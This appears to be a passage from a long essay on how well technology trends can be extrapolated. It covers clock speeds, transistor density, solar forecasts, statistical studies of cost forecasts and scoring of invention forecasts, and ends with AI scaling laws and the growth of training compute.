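A processor works in steps timed by an internal clock. Other things being equal, a faster clock means more calculations per second. Intel's first chip for the IBM personal computer, the 8088 of 1979, ran at 5 megahertz (MHz), or 5 million steps a second. By 2004 Intel sold a chip that ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), more than 750 times as fast (Gruener, *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*). Clock speed had doubled every 2.6 years on average for 25 years.

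Forecasters were at first too cautious about this trend. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, recalls that in 1989 Intel extrapolated 20 years of data to predict a clock speed of over 250 MHz for 2000. Its fastest chip in 2000 ran at about 1,500 MHz. Gelsinger, then a senior Intel engineer, went on to predict 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. The industry's joint roadmap was more careful, assuming that speeds would double about every three years until 2010 and about every five years after that (Kahng 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*).

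| Forecast | Target year | Expected clock speed | Typical top desktop chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| Intel, 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 GHz | 3.3 GHz |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3.3 GHz |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | about 4 GHz |

The roadmap's authors damped the trend, as the UN had done for electricity, and were still more than three times too high for 2010.

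The rapid rise in clock speeds ended abruptly in 2004, when Intel scrapped Tejas, its next Pentium design, apparently over power consumption, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. Intel then gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4. Sooman complained in *Intel drops plans for 4GHz Pentium 4* that Intel had originally planned versions as fast as 10 GHz. Twenty years later, the fastest production chip reached 6.2 GHz, and only in short bursts.

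The cause was heat. For decades chip makers had relied on Dennard scaling, a set of relations that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues published in 1974. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains how it works. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor of κ, typically 1.4. Then:

- κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area;
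- each one switches κ times as fast;
- each switch uses 1/κ³ as much energy, because the energy depends on capacitance, which falls by κ, and on the square of the voltage, which falls by κ².

Power per unit of area is the product of the three:

κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1

So a new generation of chips could have twice as many transistors, run 40 percent faster and produce no more heat.

This requires the voltage to keep falling. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, and at any temperature above absolute zero a few electrons have enough energy to cross it. Lower voltages require lower barriers, so more current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. By the early 2000s the leakage was too large for engineers to keep cutting the voltage at the old rate. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only by κ, and power per unit of area becomes

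κ² × κ × 1/κ = κ²

which means that it doubles with every generation. Chips were already close to 130 watts, about the most that air cooling can handle.

Designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard scaling alone allowed, by having chips do less work in each clock cycle. A cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays in the late 1980s and 12 to 25 by 2003–04. Kahng put the practical limit at about 14 to 16, so this source of speed was nearly used up as well.

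Transistor counts kept rising. Gelsinger forecast a billion transistors per chip for 2010, and Intel's best desktop processor that year had 1.17 billion, but the clock speed he forecast in the same sentence was at least six times too high. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* (2014) compares Intel's 3.8 GHz chip of 2004 with one from 2014 that ran at 4.0 GHz. The newer chip had eleven times as many transistors and used less power. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip, which work in parallel. This helps only software that can divide up its work, and single-core performance has grown much more slowly since.

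Gelsinger still forecast clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz, even though he had seen the power problem. His paper includes a projection of chip power that he calls prohibitively large, and in it he writes that "business as usual" will not work and proposes putting several processors on one chip.

Others treated the roadmap's projections almost as data. The notes to a clock-speed chart in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), posted as *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, list historical figures for 1976 to 1999 and roadmap figures for 2001 to 2016. Much of what looked like a long, steady trend was a forecast, and it was already wrong when the book came out.

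### Transistor density

Moore's law has a much better record. Gelsinger found that the number of transistors on Intel's leading chips had doubled every 1.96 years since 1971. Part of that growth came from the chips' area, which increased about 7 percent a year. Transistor density doubled about every 2.4 years, which is slower than the law's usual statement, but the rate was steady for three decades.

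The semiconductor industry worked to keep its rate of progress steady. Making a smaller transistor takes new optics, materials and machines from many suppliers, and each supplier has to start investing years before the others are ready. In 1992 American chip makers began publishing a shared 15-year roadmap to coordinate these investments, and by 2001 it had become the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS, 2001), with sponsors from five regions. Kahng, who chaired one of its working groups, counted more than 800 contributors. He listed "requirement" versus "prediction" as one of the project's tensions, because the same number served as both. The roadmap included requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, which engineers called red bricks.

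Wikipedia's *Moore's law* entry notes that some observers see the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chipmakers planned around it. That is partly right, but firms did not simply follow the plan. The 1994 roadmap projected that features would shrink by 30 percent every three years, and manufacturers did it every two, perhaps because each wanted to get there before its competitors. The roadmap also included clock speeds, but coordination did not keep them rising once chips ran too hot. It kept density rising because engineers could still find ways to make transistors smaller.

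By 2026 the trend had slowed a great deal. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, moved volume production of its A16 process to 2027. A16 fits only about 10 percent more transistors into the same area than the process before it, and A13, due in 2029, saves about 6 percent of chip area, according to index.vn's *TSMC to begin mass production of A16 chip in Q4 2026*. A full generation used to double the density. That comparison is a little unfair because A16 is mainly an existing process with a new way of delivering power, and TSMC promises larger gains from A12 in 2029. Even so, the schedule doesn't look like a doubling every two years.

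The economic version of Moore's law has held up less well. Buyers cared about the law because each transistor got cheaper, but Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* finds that the cost per transistor had been nearly flat for several generations and is now rising at TSMC's newest processes. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* also calls the classic version of the law broken. Chip makers can still put more transistors into a product by joining several chips in one package, but customers have to pay for the extra transistors.

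### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy policy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. In its main scenario, yearly solar installations repeatedly levelled off at about that year's rate. A well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra shows actual installations rising steeply, with a nearly flat projection branching off for each year's outlook.

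The world added 97 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2017. The International Energy Agency's 2018 outlook projected that annual additions would decline steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), but they reached 593 GW in 2024. A review by LUT University in Finland, published as pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), found that the agency's more ambitious scenarios were also too low.

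The IEA responds to such criticism by saying that its outlooks are not forecasts but scenarios, which work out what would follow from a given set of policies. Its *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, published in 2019, argues against extrapolating the 27 percent yearly growth in solar installations. At that rate, new capacity would exceed 2,100 GW in 2030 alone, while the stated goals of the United States, the EU, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year. Each additional solar panel is also worth less, because all of them produce power at the same time of day. Falling costs do not guarantee growth either. Onshore wind power had also become cheaper, yet yearly installations fell from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017.

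These were reasonable arguments, but simple extrapolation did better:

| Basis | Solar capacity added in a year | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IEA main scenario, 2018 | Falling from 97 GW until 2035 | 593 GW in 2024 |
| IEA net-zero scenario, 2022 | Peak of 657 GW in 2040 | 593 GW in 2024 |
| 27% growth from 2017 | 252 GW in 2021 | 160–209 GW expected late in 2021 |
| 27% growth from 2017 | 517 GW in 2024 | 593 GW in 2024 |

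The figures for 2024 and for the net-zero scenario come from the LUT review, as reported in pv magazine. The growth line that the IEA had presented as implausible was about 13 percent too low for 2024. In 2021, however, the line was well above the range that the research firm BloombergNEF then expected for the year, and anyone checking then could have concluded that the IEA was right about a slowdown.

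In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote the review of energy forecasts discussed earlier, explains what he thinks went wrong. The cost of solar panels has fallen by 20 to 25 percent each time cumulative production doubles. The world had about 400 GW of solar capacity in 2017. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would bring the total to 2,400 GW, or about 2.6 doublings, and cut the cost roughly in half. The flat scenario therefore assumes that annual installations stay the same even as the cost halves. Koomey also asks why constant policies should produce constant installations, when similar policies had produced rapid growth for a decade.

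Events have mostly supported him. By 2021 the IEA was raising its forecasts because more Chinese projects than expected were going ahead without extra subsidies, according to Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021). The difference between a scenario and a forecast can't explain the whole error. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reported that BloombergNEF, which publishes forecasts, acknowledged that they had almost always been close to or well below the outcome.

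### What separates the cases

| | Was a physical limit close? | Would anyone pay for the next step? | Was a successor ready? | Did people want the quantity itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of travel | For each engine type | Rarely, after about 1970 | No | Only at a low enough price |
| Clock speed | Yes, heat | Not for the cooling it needed | Yes, several cores per chip | No, they wanted performance |
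| Transistor density | Not for several decades | Yes, while transistors got cheaper | Yes, repeatedly | Mostly, because smaller meant cheaper |
| Solar power | No | Yes, increasingly without subsidies | None needed yet | Yes, as cheap electricity |

Of the four trends, only clock speed clearly stopped because of physics, and even there engineers could have gone further with expensive cooling. Stine's curve reached the speed of light on paper, but actual vehicles stopped tens of thousands of times short of it, mostly because nobody would pay to go faster.

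A new technology can also end a trend. The jet engine kept aircraft speed growing, but multiple cores gave computer buyers more performance without a faster clock, so manufacturers had less reason to spend money on raising clock speed. Whether a new technology keeps a forecast accurate depends on what the forecaster chose to measure. A 2001 forecast of total calculations per chip would have been much more accurate than one of clock speed.

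Gelsinger could calculate the heat problem in advance from measurements he already had. The IEA's case against solar growth, by contrast, depended on guesses about what governments and investors would do. Two examples cannot establish a rule, but a sceptic who can calculate when a trend will hit a limit has a stronger argument than one who finds the extrapolated number hard to believe.

These cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. People retell Stine's forecast because infinite speed is absurd, and Hoekstra's chart spread because the IEA repeated the same mistake year after year. Hardly anyone remembers a forecast that was 20 percent off. Counting the failures here would not show how often extrapolation fails. Measuring that requires a large set of forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out. The result can also depend on which year's forecast is chosen. The clock-speed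 forecast Intel made in 1989 was about six times too low, and the one it made in 2001 was at least six times too high.

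## How large are the errors across many technologies?

Measuring how often extrapolation fails requires applying one method to many technologies and counting all the results. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and industrial chemicals.

Technology costs follow very different paths. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Coal prices have fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no trend, and nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. It is therefore fair to ask why solar power should keep getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond answered by running hindcasts and measuring the errors.

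### A random walk with a trend

Their model is a version of Moore's law with noise. Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. Then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change, negative if the cost is falling, and n(t) is a random shock with an average of zero. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility. If K is 0.2, the cost in a typical year ends up about 20 percent above or below where the trend would have put it.

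Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year's change starts from the current cost, so the cost need not return to its earlier path after an unusual year. A forecaster who fits a straight line through the data assumes that it will. In a random walk, shocks accumulate, so forecasts further ahead are less accurate even if the forecaster knows μ exactly.

Of course, nobody knows μ exactly. Farmer and Lafond estimate it as the average of the last m yearly changes, which takes m + 1 years of data, and extend that average from the latest cost. For a forecast τ years ahead, the squared error has two sources:

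- The shocks of the next τ years add K²τ.
- The estimate of μ is itself uncertain, with a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats that mistake every year for τ years, which adds K²τ²/m.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years, and sometimes gets a value that is much too low by chance. Allowing for this multiplies the total by (m − 1)/(m − 3), so that

mean squared log error ≈ K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

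Take a technology with an estimated K of 0.2 and a forecast ten years ahead:

| | 6 years of data (m = 5) | 31 years of data (m = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks, τ | 10 | 10 |
| Misjudged trend, τ²/m | 20 | 3.3 |
| Multiplier for not knowing K | 2 | 1.07 |
| Mean squared log error | 2.4 | 0.57 |
| Typical error in the cost | a factor of 4.7 | a factor of 2.1 |

The last row is the exponential of the square root of the row above it. With six years of data and a forecast of $10, the actual value could easily be $2 or $47.

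The short record makes the errors so much larger mainly because it leads the forecaster to misjudge the trend. With five yearly changes, the estimate of μ has a standard error of 0.2/√5, or about 0.09. If the cost is actually falling by 10 percent a year, the forecaster might well measure a fall of 1 percent or 19 percent. The resulting forecast error grows in proportion to the horizon, while the error from accumulated shocks grows only with the square root of the horizon. The misjudged trend becomes the larger source of error once the horizon is longer than the record.

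### How the forecasts did

Farmer and Lafond set m to 5 for every technology and forecast up to 20 years ahead from every possible starting year, which produced 6,391 hindcasts. They then divided each error by the estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. If the model is right, the scaled errors for all technologies and horizons should follow the same bell-shaped curve, the Student t distribution.

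The errors grew with the horizon about as fast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. This is probably due to autocorrelation. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so the shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this, θ, and with θ = 0.63 the errors fit the curve well. But they chose that value to match the errors, which partly explains the good fit. When they estimated θ from the individual cost records instead, the average was about 0.25, and their tests rejected a model with θ set to that average.

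With θ = 0.63, the typical errors in the example above rise from 4.7 to about 7.5 and from 2.1 to about 2.8. The 7.5 figure is rough because the adjusted formula is inaccurate for very short records.

Technologies that improve quickly are also more volatile. The table applies the adjusted formula to some of Farmer and Lafond's estimates, using each technology's full record to forecast ten years ahead. The last column is the log error divided by the yearly trend, which gives the number of years of progress the error represents.

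| | Years of data | Fall in cost per year | Expected fall in ten years | Typical error after ten years | Error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 150-fold | a factor of 3.3 | 2.4 |
| DRAM computer memory | 37 | 36% | 90-fold | a factor of 6.6 | 4.2 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 4,400-fold | a factor of about 190 | 6.2 |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | 2.7-fold | a factor of 2.1 | 7.5 |
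| PVC plastic | 23 | 7% | 2-fold | a factor of 1.4 | 4.6 |

DNA sequencing was getting cheaper so quickly that an error by a factor of 190 amounts to about six years of progress. The forecast for solar panels was off by a much smaller factor, but it was less accurate about when the cost would reach a given level.

Two other results support extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in most detail. If rates of progress were always shifting, old data would have been misleading. They also found that forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant tendency to predict too much or too little progress. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although fewer technologies had records long enough to test. Some of the trends broke, and the errors include those breaks.

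The choice of data probably makes technology look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the early 1960s could not have known that nuclear power belonged with the 13. Most of the remaining 53 are chemicals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it stops just before the oil crisis that ruined many energy forecasts.

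Even so, expert opinion is not obviously more reliable than trend extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

### Does progress depend on time or on production?

Moore's law describes progress as a function of time, but costs may fall because manufacturers learn as they produce more. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Economists call this an experience curve, or Wright's law.

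Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasts to compare six such formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on yearly rather than cumulative production did worse at short horizons. One that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the researchers removed it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

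The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained in 1979 why the two laws are so hard to tell apart. Suppose cost falls exponentially at rate a and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r:

cost = c₀ · exp(−at)

production = q₀ · exp(rt)

Solving the second equation for t and substituting it into the first gives

cost = c₀ · (production / q₀)^(−a/r)

which is Wright's law. Anyone who sees both exponential trends will also see an experience curve, whether or not production has any effect on cost. For solar panels, a was about 0.121 and r about 0.318, so the exponent should be 0.38. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, measured it directly and also got 0.38, which means that each doubling of production cut the cost by 23 percent.

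Lafond and colleagues ran hindcasts for 51 technologies and found almost no difference in accuracy between the two laws. When one forecast was too high, the other usually was too, by a similar amount. But the test gave Wright's law an advantage, because its forecasts used the true figures for future production, which a forecaster would in practice have to predict as well. An earlier study by Stephan Alberth had found experience curves far superior, but it measured forecast horizons in doublings of production instead of years.

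If production stalled, a time trend would still predict falling costs, while an experience curve would predict that costs level off. Nagy and colleagues had few cases in which production fell substantially, so the near-tie they found between the two laws is weak evidence about what would happen then. The data also can't show whether higher production lowers costs or lower costs raise production, since people buy more when prices fall.

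*From Sputnik to Starship*, which applies Wright's law to space launches with data up to 2025, shows that the method also depends on how fast production grows and whether costs keep falling at the same rate with each doubling of cumulative production. Its central forecast is that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, assuming that the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3 percent a year, the average since 2010. The paper also finds evidence that around 2010 costs began falling faster with each doubling. If so, a forecaster using the older curve would have expected too little progress even with perfect knowledge of future launches.

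### Forecasts of inventions

Most technology forecasts are predictions that something will exist or be in use by some date, not extrapolations of a cost trend. Researchers have to judge afterwards whether it happened.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45 percent received an average rating of at least "good", the threshold for counting as accurate. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread use of computers in business were among the best rated, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

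About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communication were accurate, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright suggests that computing and communication equipment had already been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967. If so, Kahn and Wiener did well where they had a steady cost trend to rely on, even though they were forecasting uses of computers rather than prices.

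In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) compares the result with how confident Kahn and Wiener said they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as 83 percent. Muehlhauser concludes that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He admits that the wording leaves some doubt, and Kahn and Wiener deny elsewhere in the book that they are trying to predict the future.

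*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covered a wider range of sources and tested nine attributes of a forecast, including its method, subject and time horizon. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods predicted the timing of events most accurately, but expert forecasts were the most likely to describe events that happened at all. Events occurred earlier than forecast about as often as later. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, and the reason was not clear from the data.

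Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38 to 39 percent of that study's forecasts for up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14 percent of its longer-range forecasts were. The longer-range forecasts did worse even though they were allowed larger errors. A forecast counted as successful if the event occurred within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made ten years ahead could be off by three years and one made 20 years ahead by six.

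A related study for the US Department of Defense compared more methods. Carie Mullins and her team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guesses, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. But the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed. Whether a forecast was right depended mostly on chance or on factors they had not recorded.

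Kott and Perconti's own results look much better. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists gave the statements an average score of 0.76 out of 1. Statements about sensing, communication and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

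| | What was forecast | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Average rating of "good" or better | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated events | up to 10 | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated events | 11 or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–29 | Available anywhere by 2020 | 76% |

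The gap between 14 and 76 percent comes mostly from differences in scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology if any developed country had tested a working system, put one on sale or tried one in the field by 2020, even if it had arrived 15 years early or was hardly ever used. They also gave partial credit and removed the forecasters' caveats. One of the forecasts, that mortar rounds would be precision guided, was much less daring than a forecast of human hibernation. The scientists scored the forecasts two years before 2020, and nobody counted the important technologies that the five works had missed.

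Scores can depend even more on who assigns them. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Ray Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy on a list of 147 predictions. The programmer Dan Luu checked the same list and arrived at 7 percent. Luu also gave other well-known futurists very low scores, such as 3 percent for the physicist Michio Kaku. But he gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mostly for betting against other people's bold predictions.

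### Why the scores are hard to interpret

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts are when they look ten or more years ahead. He concluded that the existing studies offer little of value, for seven reasons.

The first two concern whether anyone can check a forecast. A prediction from 1972 that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to judge. A 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is too vague, because a chess program might count as one or nothing might. Even a precise forecast can't be checked if nobody kept the right statistics.

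Forecasters also seldom say how confident they are, so a score of 50 percent could come from someone who expected to be right half the time or from someone who was nearly certain. Studies rarely compare forecasts with a baseline, so nobody can tell hard questions from easy ones. Muehlhauser wants to know how well a simple poll or a straight-line extrapolation would have done on the same questions. He is not convinced by the random-guess comparison in Fye and colleagues' study, because it is unclear what a random guess about an invention would be.

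His remaining reasons are that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, that very few studies are designed well enough to show why some forecasts were more accurate than others, and that old forecasts may differ too much from the ones people need now. The design problem weakens the finding that quantitative methods work best, because Fye and colleagues compared existing forecasts whose makers had chosen their own methods. Forecasters tend to extrapolate trends where good data exist, and technologies with good data may be easier to forecast by any method.

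A follow-up study of long-range forecasts, also by Mullins and funded by Open Philanthropy, had similar problems. It treated every forecast as a prediction of the year something would first happen, which produced odd assessments of other kinds of forecasts. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusions from it.

These objections are much weaker for the work on costs. Costs are numbers, they are recorded independently, and the forecasts follow from a fixed rule that leaves no room for lenient scoring.

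### What applies to AI

The cost studies are most useful for AI quantities that resemble a unit cost, such as the price of a given amount of computing. A forecaster can estimate K for these quantities from past data and give the forecast a margin of error.

The formula also suggests that forecasts from short AI trends deserve wide margins. The time-horizon data that Whitfill and colleagues used ran from 2019 to 2025, so m is about 6. For a forecast ten years ahead, the term for error in the estimated trend is then about 17, while the term for future shocks is 10. Testing more models from the same six years would not help much. In a random walk, the estimate of the trend depends only on the first and last points, so extra points between them improve the estimate of K but not of μ. Fitting a straight line to the same data gives a narrower margin, because that method assumes progress returns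 to the line after every surprise. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts of costs on average, especially over short periods, but nobody has shown that the same is true for AI abilities.

Abilities also differ from costs in other ways. A dollar is the same unit at every point on a cost curve, but doubling task length from one hour to two may be easier or harder than doubling it from one month to two. Many of the cost figures are averages over a year and a whole industry, which smooths them, while AI records often depend on a few models from a few companies, so one release can move the trend.

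A date for human-level AI is even further from what Farmer and Lafond tested. It is a forecast of an event, like those Fye and colleagues scored, and only 14 percent of those made more than ten years ahead came true close to the predicted time. The better results for computing are somewhat encouraging, but many of Kahn and Wiener's successes in that field were predictions of new uses for machines that were already getting cheaper, while a date for human-level AI also depends on an assumed threshold.

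## Why did growth in model size and training compute depart from early extrapolations?

Around 2020, the two obvious AI trends to extrapolate were the number of parameters in the largest models and the compute used to train them. Both had been growing extremely fast, but neither continued at its early rate. Developers stopped adding parameters so quickly once they found a better use for the same compute. Training compute kept growing exponentially, but more slowly, because nobody could have paid for the earlier rate of growth for long.

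### The race for parameters

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its loss measures how far off the predictions are. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell in a very regular way as the models grew. When only the model's size holds it back,

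L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Similar formulas, known as scaling laws, relate the loss to the amount of training data and to compute.

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter, so

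C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP and D is the number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best N grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the best D in proportion to C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. By late 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia had built MT-NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and was the largest model at the time to use all its parameters on every token. Yet developers trained most of the big models after GPT-2 on roughly the same amount of text, about 300 billion tokens.

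Parameter counts were easy to plot and extrapolate. The count rose 117-fold in the 15 months from GPT-2 to GPT-3. At that rate, a model in the summer of 2021 would have had 20 trillion parameters, almost 40 times as many as MT-NLG.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question of how to divide a budget. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each level of compute. One of their three methods fitted the formula

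L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for a small model, and the third is the penalty for too little training. When C is fixed, a larger N means a smaller D. The loss is lowest where adding 1 percent to either would help equally, which gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

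If α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half. The three methods give an exponent for model size between 0.46 and 0.50, far below Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. Ten times the compute should therefore go toward training a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. The usual rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, is 20 tokens per parameter.

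To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues took the compute budget of Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, and used it to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a test with exam questions in 57 subjects.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND), FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
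| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | – |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6% |

The formula is approximate, and a fuller count gives Gopher and Chinchilla the same training compute, 5.8 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects. It also slightly outscored MT-NLG on most of the common-sense tests used for both models, with less than a seventh of the parameters and about two-thirds of the compute.

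Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this was only one comparison at large scale. Their stated precision was also implausibly high in places. One method gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed part of the data, disputes such narrow confidence intervals. Neither problem makes the older exponent credible, since it is much further from their estimate.

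Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to how the earlier experiments scheduled training. Training starts with large adjustments to the parameters and ends with small ones, and a model does best if this schedule ends when the training data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule and estimated the results of shorter runs from the loss partway through. This overestimated the loss of those runs, because the adjustments were still too large at that point. The error was greatest for the shortest runs, so at small compute budgets it favoured small models trained for longer. As a result, the best model size seemed to grow faster with budget than it really does.

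The other problem was extrapolating from small models. Many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters. On a logarithmic chart, the curve relating compute to the best model size bends slightly downward, so a straight line fitted to small models overestimates the best size for large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that their own line may still overestimate it.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their scaling laws could not all hold forever. Under their rule, large models would train on so little text that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much text. They estimated that this would happen at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and thought it was many orders of magnitude away. Less than two years later, Gopher used two-thirds of that much compute.

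The gap between the two rules widens as compute budgets grow. For 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest known training run, the 2020 formula gives roughly 70 trillion parameters and little more than a trillion tokens, while the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. A forecaster who knew the future compute budget exactly but used the 2020 formula would therefore have expected models about 35 times larger than the newer rule gives.

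Actual models are often smaller still, because the rule minimises the cost of training and leaves out the cost of use. A company that expects millions of users will train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, since a small model is cheaper to run. The blogger tmychow estimates in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that leading models of mid-2024 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and performed about as well or better. By then, parameter count was no longer a good guide to capability. Developers had found another way to get the performance they wanted, as happened with clock speed.

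### OpenAI's compute trend

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in 2018, estimates the training compute behind well-known AI results. This compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. It then grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from late 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI expected cost to limit this growth eventually but thought it could continue for several more years.

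By OpenAI's estimate, AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³. A doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5-fold a year. Extending the line from October 2017 gives:

| | Date | OpenAI trend, FLOP | Actual, FLOP | Trend too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²³ | 260 |
| MT-NLG | October 2021 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 8.6 × 10²³ | 3,100 |
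| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2.6 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 51,000 |

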